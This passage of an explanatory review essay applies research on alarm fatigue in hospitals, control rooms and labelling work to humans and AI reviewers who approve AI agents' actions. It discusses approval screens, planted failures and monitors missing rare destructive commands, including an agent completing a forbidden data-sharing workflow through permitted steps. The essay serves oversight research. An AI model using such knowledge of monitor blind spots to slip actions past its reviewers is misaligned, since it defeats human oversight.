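Hospitals have tried to cut needless alarms, but most of their studies counted alarms and did not test how staff responded. Paine, Goel and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found eight studies of ways to reduce alarms and called the best methods "promising but still unproven". In one randomised trial they describe, the alarm for low blood oxygen sounded at 85 per cent saturation instead of the usual 90. This cut alarms by 61 per cent, but patients had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen, perhaps because nurses learned of falling levels later.

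*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, by Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, tested a more selective approach on eight wards of a children's hospital. On four wards, chosen by coin toss, staff used a daily safety meeting to discuss the patients with the most alarms and adjust their monitors. Over the next day, alarms fell by 135 per patient among those discussed and by 38 among similar patients who were not. But the average alarm rate on these four wards fell by only 2 per patient per day compared with the other four, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 fewer to 6 more.

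The average hardly changed because staff discussed so few patients. Each ward had about 17 patients, and staff discussed an average of 0.85 of them a day. Removing the extra 97 alarms for each patient discussed would lower the ward's average by only about 5 alarms per patient, from 46. The most common adjustment was to stop monitoring the patient, which may be sensible but doesn't make anyone more attentive to the remaining alarms. Bonafide and colleagues did not time nurses' responses.

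*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) measured responses to alarms in a simulation where 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins. With default settings, 18 alarms sounded and participants dealt with 69 per cent of them. With settings adjusted to the patient, 11 sounded and participants dealt with 87 per cent. Both sets included the same eight alarms that needed action, but the higher percentage doesn't show that participants dealt with more of those eight. Someone who always answered them and half of the others would score about 72 per cent with default settings and 86 per cent with adjusted ones. The share of alarms handled wrongly also fell, from 9.5 to 2.6 per cent, but this figure also combines all the alarms.

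The most encouraging results come from Dartmouth-Hitchcock, an American hospital. Health Data Management's *Pulse Oximetry System Slashes Rescue Events* describes the hospital's system, which tracks patients' oxygen and heart rate continuously but pages the nurse only after a reading has been beyond its limit for 30 seconds. According to APSF (2023), a patient safety foundation, emergency rescues fell by 65 per cent and transfers to higher levels of care fell by 48 per cent. There were only two to four alarms per patient in a 12-hour shift.

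Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* reports that lowering the oxygen alarm limit from 88 to 80 per cent removed 88 per cent of low-oxygen alarms, and that a 15-second delay removed 71 per cent of the rest. Together, these changes leave about one alarm in 29. Nurses can evidently catch emergencies with very few alarms. However, the programme also introduced continuous monitoring, so nurses may have caught more emergencies because they had more information.

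Smaller cuts in alarms may not reduce nurses' alarm fatigue. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, new settings reduced an intensive care unit's alarms from 64,500 to 49,319, but alarm fatigue did not improve. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence that alarm-reduction programmes improve patient monitoring or safety.

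Industrial control rooms often limit the alarm rate. EEMUA 191, a guideline that many refineries and chemical plants follow, suggests that each operator receive, on average, no more than about one alarm every ten minutes during normal operation. Meeting this target doesn't necessarily help operators catch more faults. Showing fewer prompts may not help people supervise AI agents either, since Yan's participants blocked no more unwanted actions when they saw fewer harmless prompts.

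### Marking severity

Designers can also make serious alarms stand out from the rest. In *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021) propose four levels of alarm, from dangers that need immediate action down to equipment faults. They based the scheme on interviews with former controllers and 370 incident reports, but have not tested whether it improves responses.

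They also summarise experiments in which one automated aid made mistakes and people quickly lost trust in the others, although those still worked perfectly. The students in Berlin, by contrast, seemed to lose trust only in the function that had failed. It is therefore unclear whether a reliable top level of alarm would keep its credibility if the lower levels often gave false alarms.

How well grading works also depends on how well the system recognises danger. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is destructive, and a program marks 20 in every 1,000 as serious, including 90 per cent of the destructive ones. A marked prompt then has about a 1 in 22 chance of being destructive, which is high enough to hold most people's attention. The chance for an unmarked prompt is only 1 in 9,800. Operators will reasonably approve unmarked prompts faster, so they are likely to miss the 10 per cent of destructive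 prompts that the program failed to mark. The Therac-25's operator faced a similar problem, because the machine classed a massive overdose as a minor pause.

Some actions are dangerous only because of what came before them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

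In one trial, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the published counts.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
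|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

People with more informative screens were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, but they were also more inclined to refuse requests of either kind. The improvement in telling them apart would, by itself, have raised refusals of unsafe requests from 45 to about 55 per cent, but they rose to 76 per cent.

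Most of the improvement came from adding information. There is weaker evidence that stating the combined effect helps. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two most detailed screens.

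Hossain and colleagues did not test rare failures. Half of the requests in their study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to keep reading. The most detailed screens also take time. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take a developer 55 minutes, and many developers would probably switch them off. Such a screen seems better suited to a few consequential actions. It might have shown Grigorev the file swap that he missed.

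### Planted failures

Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell screeners afterwards whether they noticed them. This makes threats seem more common without putting anyone in danger. An employer could similarly plant errors in an AI agent's work and tell operators afterwards whether they noticed them.

The best recent evidence on this method comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment in which 290 users of a labelling platform looked for cancerous blood cells in medical images. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20 per cent of these showed a cancerous cell. For the other third, the platform revealed the correct answer after each response. Some users saw cancerous cells in 20 per cent of the images with feedback, and others saw them in 50 per cent.

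When 20 per cent of the cells were cancerous in both the images with feedback and those without, individual users missed about 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells and gave false alarms on about 10 to 15 per cent of the healthy ones. Users whose feedback images were half cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback, but gave more false alarms. They had good reason to call more cells cancerous, because prizes depended only on the images with feedback and users could not tell in advance which images those were. An operator whose bonus depends on catching planted errors would have the same incentive.

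Planted cases can add false alarms because they make faults more common, which lowers the operator's response criterion. The operator then needs less evidence to flag any command, including a harmless one. This alone does not make destructive commands easier to recognise.

Suppose one real command in 1,000 is destructive, missing it is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the operator's sensitivity (d′) is 2.5. An operator using the best criterion would stop 63 per cent of destructive commands and 15 in every 1,000 harmless ones. The table shows an operator who treats a miss as only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and who responds to planted commands as though they were real.

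| Share of commands that seem destructive | Real destructive commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (none planted) | 28% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 15 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 114 |

Planting enough failures to raise their rate to 1 in 100 corrects this operator's mistake. Raising the rate further to 1 in 10 causes about 360 more false alarms for each additional destructive command caught, which is too many if a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Planted failures are useful when operators object too rarely, but an employer has to count false alarms to know when to stop adding failures. Operators may also gain practice, as they do in training with failures, though probably only with the kinds the employer plants.

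Employers can also use planted errors to measure attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests giving an operator who misses a planted error a break, a different task or more training. It warns that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge performance.

Adding reviewers does not reliably reduce the number of serious failures missed. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which only 10 per cent of images showed a cancerous cell. Individual students missed 51 per cent of these cells, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. If three independent reviewers each catch 30 per cent of destructive commands, a majority vote will catch only 22 per cent. If one objection is enough to stop a command, they will catch 66 per cent. But if each reviewer also objects to 5 per cent of harmless commands,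 the group will stop 14 per cent of those. Reviewers who share a bias will gain less from working together.

Asking people how sure they are worked better. Some of the labellers gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. Epping and colleagues then corrected these probabilities using the images with known answers:

ln[q / (1 − q)] = a × ln[p / (1 − p)] + b,

where p is the original probability, q is the corrected one, and a and b are the values that best fit the known answers. If a is 1 and b is 1.5, for example, a judgement of 30 per cent becomes 66 per cent.

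When only 20 per cent of the feedback images were cancerous, yes-or-no votes from nine people missed 28 per cent of the cancerous cells. Correcting each person's probabilities separately raised individuals' misses to about 60 per cent. But correcting the group's average as well cut the group's misses to about 9 per cent, and false alarms were about 3 per cent. People's doubts evidently contained useful information that is missing from yes-or-no answers.

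This method would be hard to use for critical failures of AI agents. It needed several opinions on each image and many known cases, and a rate of one image in five is far from rare. A simpler version might still help by letting a developer mark a command as doubtful and send it to a colleague without having to refuse it.

### Requiring people to think before approving

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, proposes a more direct way to engage operators. At high-stakes moments, the system would ask questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" It could also have operators record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which should reduce anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one has already seen. The paper does not test these measures, and it acknowledges early evidence that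 people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

Having to give a reason might make an operator notice that they don't know what a command will do. But a developer could learn to type the same reason every time, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) tested a laminated card placed under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit for 15 days. The card reminded nurses to check the monitor and its settings and to identify the type of alarm, but did not require them to give reasons. Average response times fell from 35.5 to 30.1 seconds for medium-priority alarms and from 13 to 10 seconds for critical alarms.

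This is weak evidence that the card helped with serious alarms. Topçu and colleagues did not assign units at random, and no critical alarms occurred in the three comparison units. Nurses in those units took an average of 56.5 seconds to respond to medium-priority alarms both before and after, with exactly the same spread, which is surprising for two separate days of observation. Nurses also knew researchers were watching, and two weeks is too short to tell whether they would stop noticing the card.

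An experimenter could test required reasons by comparing operators who must write a reason before approving with others who must only wait equally long. If both groups caught the same number of planted failures, the benefit would come from slowing down. The time required depends mainly on how often operators must give a reason. If each reason takes 20 seconds, writing one for each of 100 daily prompts takes about 33 minutes, while writing one for only the five most serious takes less than two minutes.

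### AI reviewers

Automated reviewers don't get bored, and the one in Anthropic's test caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Hossain and colleagues also tested the program behind their approval screens on its own, and it detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. When the program could block actions itself, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43 to 5 per cent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

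An AI reviewer may still neglect rare faults if it learned from people who neglected them. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on their participants' labels. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels that missed 28 per cent of cancerous cells missed 24 per cent. Among the networks trained on labels from the 20 per cent condition, those trained on the corrected group labels had the lowest miss rate. A company that trains a reviewer on developers' past approvals could have the same problem.

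Instructions can also lead a model to leave out dangers it can report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding. The models almost always reported the life-threatening finding when asked for all significant findings, but often left it out when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule.

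| Model | Reported the dangerous finding when asked about the nodule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

These models are older than today's best, and one flagship model that Shin tested reliably reported dangers outside its task. The models omitted findings outside the task whether or not they were rare, so the problem differs from the prevalence effect. But the two could occur together in practice, because someone who sets up an AI reviewer will probably tell it to look for common faults, which makes rare ones more likely to fall outside its instructions.

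Shin also tried adding a separate AI reviewer with an open-ended task. It restored every omitted finding in 24 cases, which is encouraging, but 24 cases are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 12 per cent.

In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small open-weight models repeatedly use a software tool and varied how often it failed, from one call in 5 to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at 28 words, at a failure rate of one in 20, and were 17 to 19 words long at the three lowest rates. The models' stated confidence was generally higher when failures were rarer.

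Mao had expected the explanations to become much shorter once failures became very rare, and they did not. But the length of an explanation doesn't show whether a model would have detected the failure itself, and the prompt had already drawn the models' attention to it. The models also saw only a limited stretch of recent history and a summary of the rest, so they may not have registered a long run of successes as a person would. We can't tell from this design whether a model that reviews thousands of harmless commands becomes more likely to approve a destructive one. A reviewer that judges each command in a new session, with no record of earlier ones, could not change in that way, but it would miss dangers that build up over several steps.

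### Remedies for minor errors and for needless prompts

Removing or downgrading needless prompts makes sense when a program can reliably recognise them, because they don't show whether the agent is working properly. For the remaining prompts, marking severity and stating consequences seem worth trying. Requiring operators to give reasons is a poor fit for routine prompts, because it adds effort to decisions that rarely matter.

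Hiding real minor errors from operators is riskier than hiding style problems such as clumsy variable names, because some minor errors share a cause with critical failures. Operators need to know about those errors even if another program has already corrected them. A formatting tool can fix style problems before anyone reviews the code, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends automatic checks for properties that don't require judgement. How an error is handled should depend on what else its cause could do, as well as on the harm it did this time.

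Common faults can draw attention away from rare ones, so a separate review only for irreversible actions might work better than asking one person to correct the code and watch for disasters in the same pass. Planted failures would suit such a review because real ones would be rare. Shin's result with a second AI reviewer offers some indirect support for separating the tasks, but researchers still need to test this with people.
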